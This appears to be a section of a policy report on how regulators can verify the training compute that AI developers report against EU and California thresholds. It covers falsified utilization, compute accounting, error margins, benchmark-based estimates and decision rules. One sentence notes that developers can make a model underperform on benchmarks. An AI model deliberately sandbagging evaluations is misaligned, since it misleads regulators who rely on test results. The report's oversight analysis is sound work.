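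Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, using 12.6 million H100-hours at 40% utilization. It reports half the real number of tokens, which gives an operation count of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. It then has to make the chip records match. If it reports only 6.3 million hours, the cloud provider's invoice will show twice as many. But if it reports all the hours and a utilization of 20%, the chip-based estimate also comes to 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the invoice matches the log. The utilization wouldn't look suspicious either, because Beam's developer reported 18–21% for pretraining.

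To catch this, the investigator needs evidence of what the chips did in those hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes partial re-running. The developer keeps checkpoints, training data, settings and the random seed, and an inspector repeats short segments of the training run to see whether they lead from one checkpoint to the next. If the developer had left half the training steps out of its records, the declared steps would not reproduce the change between checkpoints. The method works only if the developer kept all this material. Between rival governments, it also requires a data center that both sides trust with model weights and code. A domestic regulator might need only a supervised session on the developer's own cluster.

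A rerun also shows how fast the hardware can train the model, but a developer could deliberately slow the rerun down. The investigator should compare the rerun's speed with the step numbers and save times of the original checkpoints. Erben and colleagues suggest that comparing figures from different developers could make the check more reliable. Unusually low utilization on common chips would be worth asking about, although published figures vary too much for it to prove anything. Interviews with employees could also help, as could chips that count their own operations. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes such chips, but Ansari considers them still in need of research.

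### The tenfold trigger

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require every developer to report both an operation count and an accelerator-hour estimate. A regulator could add a third estimate by inferring the hours from energy use. Under the proposal, estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten, or that conflict with other information from the developer, would count as evidence of non-compliance, and the regulator could then demand the inputs to each formula. Erben and colleagues consider this highly feasible because the AI Act already requires much of the documentation and lets the Commission ask for more.

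The energy estimate is a useful addition if it starts from a meter reading, but it mainly tests the reported hours, because converting hours to FLOP still requires the utilization. In the hypothetical case of the halved token count, it would expose a false number of hours but probably not a false utilization.

Erben and colleagues caution that honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, so a gap of that size is poor evidence of fraud. The average gap across their 23 models was 1.4, with a spread of plus or minus 0.68. They also caution that matching documents can't rule out fraud. To verify the figures directly, the regulator or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware.

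The tenfold trigger is too loose to help enforce a compute threshold. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and California's of 10^26 differ by only a factor of ten. A developer that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could get below the EU threshold by understating the total by slightly more than half, and it would have a strong incentive to make its two estimates match. Gaps larger than tenfold are more likely to come from bookkeeping mistakes, such as using total instead of active parameters for a mixture-of-experts model.

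Combining the two estimates can make the problem worse. The measurement guidance annexed to the study by Erben and colleagues specifies the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower figure than the geometric mean does. Suppose a developer reports an operation count of 6 × 10^24 FLOP and an accelerator-hour estimate of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. These differ by a factor of 4.2, well below the trigger. Their geometric mean is 1.22 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, but their harmonic mean is 9.7 × 10^24, just below it. A regulator should find out why the estimates differ before averaging them.

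A gap larger than a factor of ten is still reasonable grounds for suspecting non-compliance, but the regulator needs to start asking questions at a much smaller gap. It could investigate any gap larger than a factor of two, and any gap at all if the estimates fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Estimates of 9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 differ by only 22%, but the developer's legal duties may depend on which is more accurate.

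Estimates can be worth questioning even when they match. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. These models' benchmark scores are a reason to examine the records but can't replace them.

### Compute accounting

Comparing estimates of one run won't reveal another run that the developer never mentioned. Compute accounting looks for undeclared work by starting with everything a cluster could have done. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, the operator keeps a register of what its chips were doing, an inspector verifies the entries, and the two compare the sum with the cluster's capacity:

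Remainder = estimated capacity − declared and verified uses

The remainder is the most compute that could be undeclared. If it is below a threshold, the cluster can't have hosted an entire undeclared run above that threshold. The investigator has to add up the remainders across all the developer's clusters and successive periods, because a run can move from one cluster to another and continue from a checkpoint.

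Suppose a developer had 20,000 H100s for 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours. An inspector has verified every entry in its ledger.

| Declared use | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the final model | 0.9 × 10^25 |
| Experiments and discarded branches | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Training smaller models | 0.3 × 10^25 |
| Serving customers | 0.8 × 10^25 |
| **Total** | **3.5 × 10^25** |

At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed 1.54 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate of what they actually performed depends on what share of that peak the investigator thinks they reached on average.

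| Average utilization | Estimated capacity | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 30% | 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 35% | 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 40% | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

The ledger rules out an undeclared run above the EU's systemic-risk threshold if average utilization was 25%, but not if it was 30%. Each percentage point of utilization adds about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to the estimated capacity, so an error of 6.5 points is as large as the threshold. Few investigators would know a mixed cluster's average utilization that precisely. With 100,000 chips, an error of 1.3 points would be as large as the threshold.

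Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a version of the calculation that uses chip-hours:

Chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization)

They recommend assuming a high utilization, because under a low assumption an operator could finish its declared work sooner than expected and secretly use the spare hours. At 40% utilization, the declared work accounts for 24.6 million of the 43.2 million chip-hours in the invented ledger. The other 18.6 million are unexplained and would be enough for another 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. But an honest developer whose chips averaged 23% would have needed all 43.2 million hours for the declared work, and under the 40% assumption it could not account for the 18.6 million.

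Baker and colleagues acknowledge this risk of false alarms. They say utilization can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. A verifier could narrow that range by using the best figures that similar jobs have achieved on similar clusters, or even by helping the operator run its work more efficiently. Separate figures for training and for serving customers would also help.

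Investigators can also use sensors to identify what the chips were doing, then count the hours that match a verified job. A chip-hour spent serving customers can't also be a full hour of training. This method doesn't require estimating utilization, but Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might compress a declared job into fewer hours while imitating its normal power pattern. Total energy is less informative. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that with a power record alone, hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chips' peak capacity in the declared number format could go undetected. Rerunning the declared work and imposing other restrictions could reduce this to about 6%.

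An investigator can also reduce the compute to be accounted for by excluding chips that couldn't have taken part in a large run. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between small groups of chips, of 128 for example, so that they can serve customers but can't efficiently train one model together. Suppose 8,000 of the 20,000 chips had such limits throughout the period and did all the customer work. The other 12,000 could have performed 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization, and their declared uses come to 2.7 × 10^25. This leaves 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP unaccounted for, just below the EU threshold, compared with 2.7 × 10^25 when all 20,000 chips are counted.

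Scher and Thiergart note that better methods for training across slow connections could make this exclusion ineffective. Under the EU's counting rule, the excluded chips could also have contributed by generating private synthetic data, which doesn't require fast connections between groups of chips.

Even when an investigator can measure how many operations the chips performed, recomputation leaves a gap between that count and the declared total. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares a run of 10^25 FLOP, but its chips executed 1.5 × 10^25 because of recomputation. No declared use explains the extra 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and an operator could try to hide other work in that gap.

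The example also shows why an investigator should check the developer's explanation. Repeating the whole forward pass once increases the operations by a third, to about 1.33 × 10^25. The developer would have to explain the remaining 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP some other way, such as by having repeated some calculations more than once. Baker and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on the highest ratio of executed to required operations. The strictest rule would allow no recomputation, but that would make training substantially less efficient.

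### Resolving a mismatch

When two estimates disagree, the investigator should first check that both cover the same work, then look for errors in converting chip time to operations, and only then consider whether any work is missing. The table applies these steps to an invented run.

| Check | What the investigator finds | Accelerator-hour estimate | Operation count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | A gap of a factor of 4.4 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
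| Scope | A fifth of the estimate was evaluations and discarded branches | 3.2 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Number format | The estimate combined an 8-bit peak with utilization measured against the 16-bit peak | 1.6 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Recomputation | The utilization was HFU, with full recomputation | 1.2 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Restarts | 5% of the work repeated steps lost in failures | 1.14 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
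| Missing stages | Another team ran a later training stage of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.14 × 10^25 | 1.14 × 10^25 |

When two estimates disagree, the first thing to check is whether they cover the same work. The list of jobs behind each figure should show which stages it includes. The number format is next because it can cause a twofold error, and the training configuration and the definition of utilization are usually enough to determine which format was used. Recomputation has a smaller effect, and the same configuration can show whether it was used. Checkpoint step numbers help identify work repeated after restarts.

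The first four corrections all lower the accelerator-hour estimate. Only adding the missing stage raises the operation count, and it puts the run above the EU threshold. The developer's operation count had wrongly put the run below that threshold, even though the initial gap was less than half the size needed to set off the tenfold trigger.

Stages can be missing from the records because different teams keep their own, or because a developer deliberately leaves them out. The first checkpoint may help show whether the records begin at the start of training. Scher and Thiergart suggest requiring developers to start from random parameters that an inspector can reproduce from a recorded seed. If the first checkpoint doesn't match those parameters, the model may have started from parameters trained in an earlier run. The investigator also has to look for stages that ran on another company's chips.

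Each correction needs its own evidence, because agreement between the estimates proves nothing if the investigator reached it by assuming more recomputation or more lost time until they matched. If a configuration file shows selective recomputation, for example, the investigator can't subtract a full quarter just because that would close the gap. The investigator should report any remaining difference as unexplained.

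### Itemized compute reports

These checks are much easier if the developer has kept a breakdown of its total compute. Casper and colleagues want developers to produce an auditable, itemized report that justifies every estimate and exemption. They compare it to the accounts companies file with financial regulators. Those filings help officials spot problems and give companies a reason to check their own figures.

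Erben and colleagues list what a developer should document, including the cluster used for each stage, measured utilization, training time, architecture and the assumptions behind its estimates. They also suggest a formula for each stage, linked to the records that supply its inputs. A developer's report could have one line per job, with its dates, chips, hours, number format, recomputation setting and token count. Each line would also show whether the work counts toward the legal total and which invoice or other outside record supports the hours.

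The report should also list excluded work, so that its line items could add up to the whole cluster's hours and an investigator could also use it for compute accounting. If the developer left out a job, the invoice total would be higher than the sum of the report's line items, unless the developer had also inflated the hours of other jobs.

Some entries would still be estimates. A developer that buys output from another company's model may not know how much compute it took to produce. Casper and colleagues would allow reasonable estimates here, much as accountants estimate the fair value of assets. They suggest that regulators publish acceptable methods, error margins and templates. The price paid is easy to audit even when the compute isn't, so a large purchase with a very small compute estimate would be worth examining.

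The AI Act's documentation rules require providers to report computational resources and training time but don't explicitly require a breakdown by job. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, identifies a related weakness in safety testing, where providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation but don't have to disclose that they made this choice. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices. An itemized compute report would similarly show decisions about scope, which can change a total more than any measurement error.

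### Checks carried out by late 2026

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have published a recalculation of a developer's training compute or a comparison of its figures with outside records. In April, Ansari wrote that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on self-reported figures and had no independent technical way to verify them. The AI Office has since gained its enforcement powers. According to Mätzler, it has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, but there is no public sign that this has led to a check of training compute.

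Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. If these teams had access to clusters and job logs, they could do the direct verification that Erben and colleagues say documents can't replace, but they would need a mandate to examine compute as well as safety.

Outside analysts have compared estimates for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and the 23 models in the study by Erben and colleagues, using figures that the developers chose to publish. These comparisons are good evidence that the formulas work, but they don't show how often an investigator would catch a developer that had altered its records to stay below a threshold.

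## Error margins and the decision at a threshold

Even after reconciling the records, an investigator has only an estimate of the training compute and must still decide whether the model crosses a threshold. Under the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, an error of 30% would not change the status of a model estimated at 4 × 10^25, but it could put a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 on either side.

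### Random error, bias and scope

Random error varies from one measurement to the next and is about as likely to make a figure too high as too low. For example, if chips slow down in the midday heat, an investigator who samples utilization at only a few moments in a long run may get a figure that is too high or too low. Taking more samples reduces this error.

Systematic error, or bias, pushes every measurement in the same direction. If a developer's software counts full activation recomputation as part of the model's operations, every utilization reading is a third too high. More readings from the same software won't reduce this error, so the investigator has to find the mistake, usually by comparing the readings with evidence that doesn't depend on that software.

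Two people can agree on every operation the chips performed and still report totals that differ by a factor of three, because they apply different counting rules. This is a disagreement about scope, not a measurement error, and widening the error margin to cover both totals would hide it. It is better to calculate one estimate per rule, each with its own margin.

Averaging reduces random error but not bias. Suppose an investigator takes 100 independent utilization readings, each with a random error of about 20%. Averaging divides that error by the square root of the number of readings, which reduces it to about 2%. But if every reading includes recomputation, the average is still a third too high, and the close agreement among the readings makes it look more reliable than it is. Similarly, averaging an operation count with an accelerator-hour estimate doesn't remove the bias if both rely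 on the same wrong parameter count.

Complete records don't give an exact total either. Erben and colleagues point out that driver settings, compilers and the chips' instruction sets can affect the final count, and suggest that regulators allow a margin of error.

### How errors combine

An accelerator-hour estimate multiplies several numbers, so a utilization figure that is 10% too high makes the total 10% too high. When the inputs have small, independent errors, these partly cancel:

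Combined error ≈ √(first error² + second error² + …)

If the investigator knows the hours to within 2% and utilization to within 10%, the combined error is √(2² + 10²), or 10.2%. Knowing the hours exactly would reduce the error only to 10%, so the investigator should spend any remaining effort on utilization. If both inputs were too high by the full amount, the total would be 1.02 × 1.10 times the true figure, or 12% too high.

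Large errors are easier to work with as factors than as percentages. Epoch AI considers 30–50% utilization typical. For an outsider who assumes that range and knows the chips and hours exactly, the highest estimate of total compute is still 1.7 times the lowest. The best single guess for utilization is the geometric mean, about 39%, which is within a factor of 1.3 of both ends.

Suppose the outsider also knows the number of chips only to within a factor of 1.5 and the length of the run to within a factor of 1.3. In the worst case, the total is off by a factor of 1.3 × 1.5 × 1.3, or about 2.5. If the three errors are independent, applying the square-root formula to the logarithms of the factors gives a more realistic factor of about 1.7.

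Total compute is the sum of the compute used in each training stage, so a given percentage error in one stage affects the total in proportion to that stage's share. Suppose pretraining took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, give or take 5%, and reinforcement learning took 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of two. The total is 10^25 FLOP, with a likely range of 9.3 × 10^24 to 1.11 × 10^25. Reinforcement learning is only a tenth of the total but contributes more uncertainty than pretraining.

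### The Commission's 30% rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider may use any estimation method as long as the result is, in its best judgment, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must also document its method, its assumptions and the uncertainties. The Commission allows this margin because precise estimates can be difficult, especially before training is complete. A notification gives the total to two significant figures and describes any approximations.

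If a provider reports R and the estimate meets this standard, the true total is between 0.7 × R and 1.3 × R. The report settles the model's status only if both ends are on the same side of the threshold:

- The true total is below 10^25 FLOP if R is below 10^25 ÷ 1.3, or about 7.7 × 10^24.
- The true total is above 10^25 FLOP if R is above 10^25 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43 × 10^25.

If a reported value falls between those two figures, the true value could be on either side of the threshold. For the 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models, this range runs from 7.7 × 10^22 to 1.43 × 10^23. Two of the eight models that the Commission uses as worked examples fall within it, and a third, at 7.5 × 10^22, is just below it.

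A model can therefore exceed the threshold by nearly 30% and still have an acceptable report below it. For example, if the true total is 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP, a report of 9.9 × 10^24 is within the margin. A model trained with 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP could also have an acceptable report just above the threshold.

Read literally, the rule even lets a provider choose the side of the threshold that suits it. A provider that believes its total is 1.2 × 10^25 could report 9.5 × 10^24, because its real estimate is within 30% of the reported figure. The words "best judgement" suggest that the Commission expects an honest central estimate, but in the text they apply to whether the figure is accurate enough, not to how the provider chose it. The provider would still have to document the uncertainty and would risk a fine if the Commission found the report misleading.

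Letting developers choose their method has a similar effect. Suppose a developer's operation count is 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and its accelerator-hour estimate is 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP. The two differ by a factor of 1.4, which is normal for honest estimates. If the true total is 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, both figures are within the margin, and the developer may report either.

The guidelines don't specify how often an estimate must be within 30%. If the margin is a 90% range, one true total in ten will fall outside it, so the limits of the undecided band are less firm than they look.

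The range of uncertainty around the threshold is wider for companies that modify somebody else's model. Their threshold is one-third of the original model's training compute, and their estimates of both that compute and the compute used for the modification may be off by 30%. If the reported ratio is between 0.18 and 0.62, the true ratio could be above or below one-third.

### Other margins and approved limits

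If an estimate is accurate to within a factor of k in either direction, the undecided band runs from the threshold divided by k to the threshold multiplied by k.

| Error factor | Undecided band at 10^25 (EU) | Undecided band at 10^26 (California) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9.1 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 5.0 × 10^24 to 2.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 to 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^26 |
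| 10 | 1.0 × 10^24 to 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^27 |

The same calculation works for a limit in an approved training plan. Suppose a plan allows 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the developer's records are accurate to within a factor of 1.1. An estimate below 7.3 × 10^24 shows that the developer complied, and one above 8.8 × 10^24 shows that it didn't. A developer that wants to be able to prove compliance should therefore plan to use less than 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

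The plan could also avoid the problem by defining the limit in terms of a particular record. For example, it could set the total equal to the data loader's token count times an agreed number of operations per token. The true number of operations might differ slightly, but both sides would compare the same figure with the limit.

The margin also shrinks during a run as measurements replace forecasts. Suppose a developer expects to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP and is halfway through. If it knows the compute used so far to within 5% and can forecast the rest to within 30%, its estimate for the whole run has an error of about 15%. The Commission expects a provider whose first estimate is below the threshold to keep monitoring its actual and expected compute, so the provider should normally know before it crosses the threshold that it is likely to do so.

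### Typical errors by method

The table gives rough errors for each kind of evidence. A factor applies in both directions.

| Evidence | Investigator | Typical error | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and token logs | Developer or regulator | About 7% | Derived from the gap between the simple and detailed counts for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Job logs and measured utilization | Developer or regulator | About 10% | Derived from errors of 2% in hours and 10% in utilization |
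| Published accelerator-hours | Outsider | Factor of 1.3 | Derived from Epoch AI's 30–50% utilization range |
| Chip time without the number format | Outsider | Factor of up to 4 | Epoch AI, for the medical model MedBERT |
| Cloud bill without the contract price | Regulator or outsider | Factor of 1.5, before utilization | Derived from H100 prices of $1.50 to $3.53 an hour |
| Site electricity bill | Regulator or outsider | Factor of 1.4, before utilization | Derived from the range of results for the invented 30 GWh run |
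| Power sensors on the chips | Researcher with calibration data | Median of 10–15% | Measured on two V100s |
| Benchmark scores | Outsider | Factor of 2.2 on average | Epoch AI's tests on models with known compute |

These figures assume that the evidence covers the whole run and nothing else. A missing training stage could cause a larger error than anything in the first two rows. The table leaves out chip inventories and satellite images, which give only upper limits.

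Epoch AI labels the entries in its model database according to their uncertainty. Each label represents a 90% range.

| Label | 90% range | Typical evidence | Estimate needed for the whole range to exceed 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | Reported figures, or an estimate that only has to assume utilization | 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | Further gaps, such as an unknown number format | 10^26 |
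| Speculative | Factor of 31 | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time | 3.1 × 10^26 |

The labels are coarse. "Confident" covers both totals that a developer reported directly, which may be accurate to a few percent, and totals based on an assumed utilization. Each label also reflects the least certain of a model's parameters, dataset size and compute, so a model with well-documented compute could have a poor label because its dataset size is unknown. For a model near a threshold, the basis of the compute estimate is a better guide to its error than the label.

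### Compute from benchmark scores

When a developer publishes neither its token count nor its hardware use, benchmark scores may be the only evidence of a model's training compute. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then estimates the undisclosed model's compute from each curve and takes the median. To allow for progress in training methods, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

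Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For the last three rows of the table, Epoch AI left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Model left out | Actual FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
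| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

Two of the seven estimates put a model on the wrong side of 10^25. Qwen2.5 72B and the middle Llama 3 model were both below the threshold, but the estimates based on their scores were well above it. A regulator that relied on scores alone would have wrongly accused both developers.

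Training compute is even harder to estimate for distilled models, because a student's scores partly reflect the compute used to train its teacher. The Commission's rule excludes the teacher's compute, so an estimate based on those scores would usually be too high.

Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, cause a similar error. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning training lets a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of conventional post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training. If the price per operation is the same for both, a curve fitted to conventional models would overstate the reasoning model's compute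 by a factor of about nine.

Because of this effect, a model can even outperform one trained with more compute. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding, but probably used less training compute. Reasoning models also do better when they use more compute to answer, which doesn't count toward training compute. Epoch AI therefore doesn't estimate reasoning models' training compute from benchmark scores.

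Erben and colleagues note that developers can also design or prompt a model to underperform on benchmarks, and that the model a regulator tests may not match the one the public uses. They suggest using benchmark scores for spot checks on models reported as clearly below the threshold.

### Which models are above 10^25

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP, with entries up to about mid-2025. It labels nine of the estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no compute figure.

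| Model | Estimated FLOP | Epoch AI's label | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | High-precision | Parameters and tokens |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | High-precision | Parameters and tokens |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision | Training time, available chips and company statements |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Hardware and training time |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Training cost and a cloud provider's price |
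| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Comparison with other models |
| o3 | None | Speculative | Its likely base model and OpenAI's chips |

The classifications of Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron-4 340B rest on good data, because their developers published the inputs to the operation count. Grok-3's estimate relies on less direct evidence, but would still put the model above 10^25 if it were 30 times too high. For o3, Epoch AI reasons that OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had enough chips to train at that scale. This argument is plausible, but it only addresses what OpenAI could have done.

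GPT-4 is between these extremes. The list calls its estimate low-precision. Epoch AI's database documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the information about its hardware and training time comes from secondhand reports.

Six of the 25 models with figures, including Mistral Large, are within the undecided band of the 30% rule. A cloud price 10% higher than the one Epoch AI used would bring Mistral Large's estimate down to the threshold. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes are below 10^25, though it can't confidently rule out that they are above it.

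Inflection-2.5 is on the list because Epoch AI assumed that it used at least as much compute as its predecessor, Inflection-2, which it outperformed. Its developer said that it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP if GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25. Epoch AI raised the estimate to 10^25, the figure the developer had reported for Inflection-2. But a developer can improve a model with better data and methods instead of more compute. The 40% figure alone would put Inflection-2.5 above the threshold only if GPT-4 had used more than 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the evidence on GPT-4 is too weak to rule that out.

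Public evidence is even thinner around California's threshold of 10^26. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Grok-3 was the first model in its data with an estimate above that figure. Grok-3's actual compute would still be above 10^26 even if the estimate were four times too high. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4 probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so it is uncertain whether that model crossed the threshold.

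GPT-4.5 may also have been above 10^26, although the list puts it at 6.4 × 10^25. The article on GPT-5 uses $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining and about $500 million for training Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the same cost per operation, $200 million would buy 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about three times the list's figure. This isn't a firm revision, because Epoch AI gives the $200 million only as an illustration and the two companies may have paid different prices. Benchmark scores could also explain the gap, since they understate the compute of a model that gained less from its training than its competitors.

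In September 2026, Epoch AI still described Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Some newer models have probably used more compute, but outsiders don't have the evidence to estimate it reliably.

The number of models near the thresholds will probably grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above 10^25 and two above 10^26 in April 2025. They forecast 103–306 above 10^25 and 45–148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. They expect about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, and their assumptions imply similar numbers in each tenfold range below that. At that rate, about four new models a year would be in the undecided band around 10^25.

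### Decision rules

A regulator needs a rule for models in that band, and rough probabilities make it easier to choose one. The table gives these probabilities, assuming that errors follow a bell curve, that the 30% margin is a 90% range, and that the regulator knows nothing else about the model.

| Reported FLOP | Chance that the true total exceeds 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 7.7 × 10^24 | 5% |
| 8.0 × 10^24 | 9% |
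| 9.0 × 10^24 | 27% |
| 1.0 × 10^25 | 50% |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 69% |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 82% |
| 1.43 × 10^25 | 95% |

Under a **central estimate** rule, a model counts as above the threshold if the best single estimate is above it. The European Commission's guidelines mostly work this way, since a provider must notify if its "estimated value" meets the threshold. The rule is simple, treats errors in both directions equally and keeps the threshold where the legislature put it. But a provider reporting 9 × 10^24 FLOP has no duty to notify, despite a 27% chance that its model is above the threshold. The rule also gives providers a reason to choose the lower of two defensible estimates.

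Under another standard in the same passage of the guidelines, a provider may have to notify during training if crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely". A 27% chance might meet that standard, but the guidelines don't give a number. Erben and colleagues use a stricter phrase, "reasonable certainty", and ask regulators to define it.

**Upper end.** A model counts as above the threshold if the top of its error range is above it. With a 30% margin, every model with a reported total of 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP or more would count. Few models that crossed the threshold would be missed, and developers would have a reason to keep better records, since a narrower margin would let them train closer to the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend that notifications include expected utilization, hardware failure rates, and minimum and maximum training times, which would let a regulator calculate the range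 independently.

The drawback is that many models below the threshold would count as above it. In effect, the regulator would lower the threshold to 7.7 × 10^24 without changing the law. The rule would be unreasonable with an outsider's estimate, because with an error factor of ten it would cover any model estimated above 10^24.

How much this matters depends on what happens to a model that the rule wrongly covers. In the EU, its provider can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission will consider how far its compute exceeds the threshold. The provider of a model at 1.1 × 10^25 has a much better argument than the provider of one at 10^26, especially now that the largest known run is about 50 times the threshold. But the extra duties continue until the Commission accepts the argument, so a mistake still makes the provider spend time and money.

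**Burden of proof on the developer.** Inside the undecided band, a model counts as above the threshold unless the developer can show from its records that it is below. The developer has the token counts and job logs, so it can usually settle the question most easily. Without such a rule, a developer could benefit from losing its records, because the regulator could not prove that the model crossed the threshold.

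The rule is harder to justify for models that finished training before any law required records, and for small companies that relied on another company's data or model. It could also lead a regulator to accuse developers on weak evidence and leave them to disprove the accusation. Requiring a reasonably good estimate inside the band before the burden shifts would reduce that risk.

The EU guidelines require a provider above the threshold to supply the evidence that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The guidelines don't specify who has to prove the compute figure itself when the provider and the Commission disagree about it.

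The choice between the central estimate and the upper end depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. A regulator that wants to minimize the expected cost should treat a model as above the threshold when the chance that it crossed is greater than:

Cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed crossing)

If a missed crossing and a false alarm are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%, which corresponds to the central estimate. If a missed crossing is four times as bad, the cutoff is 20%, and the rule applies to reports of about 8.7 × 10^24 or more. The upper-end rule, with its 5% cutoff, makes sense only if a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

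The consequences of an error differ between decisions, so the decisions don't all need the same rule. A request for records is a small burden on a developer, and a regulator could reasonably send one whenever the upper end of the range crosses the threshold. Whether the central estimate crosses the threshold is a fair test for notification. A fine for failing to notify needs stronger evidence, such as a range that is entirely above the threshold or proof that the developer knew its report was wrong. Otherwise, the Commission could punish a provider for an error that the Commission's own guidelines allow.
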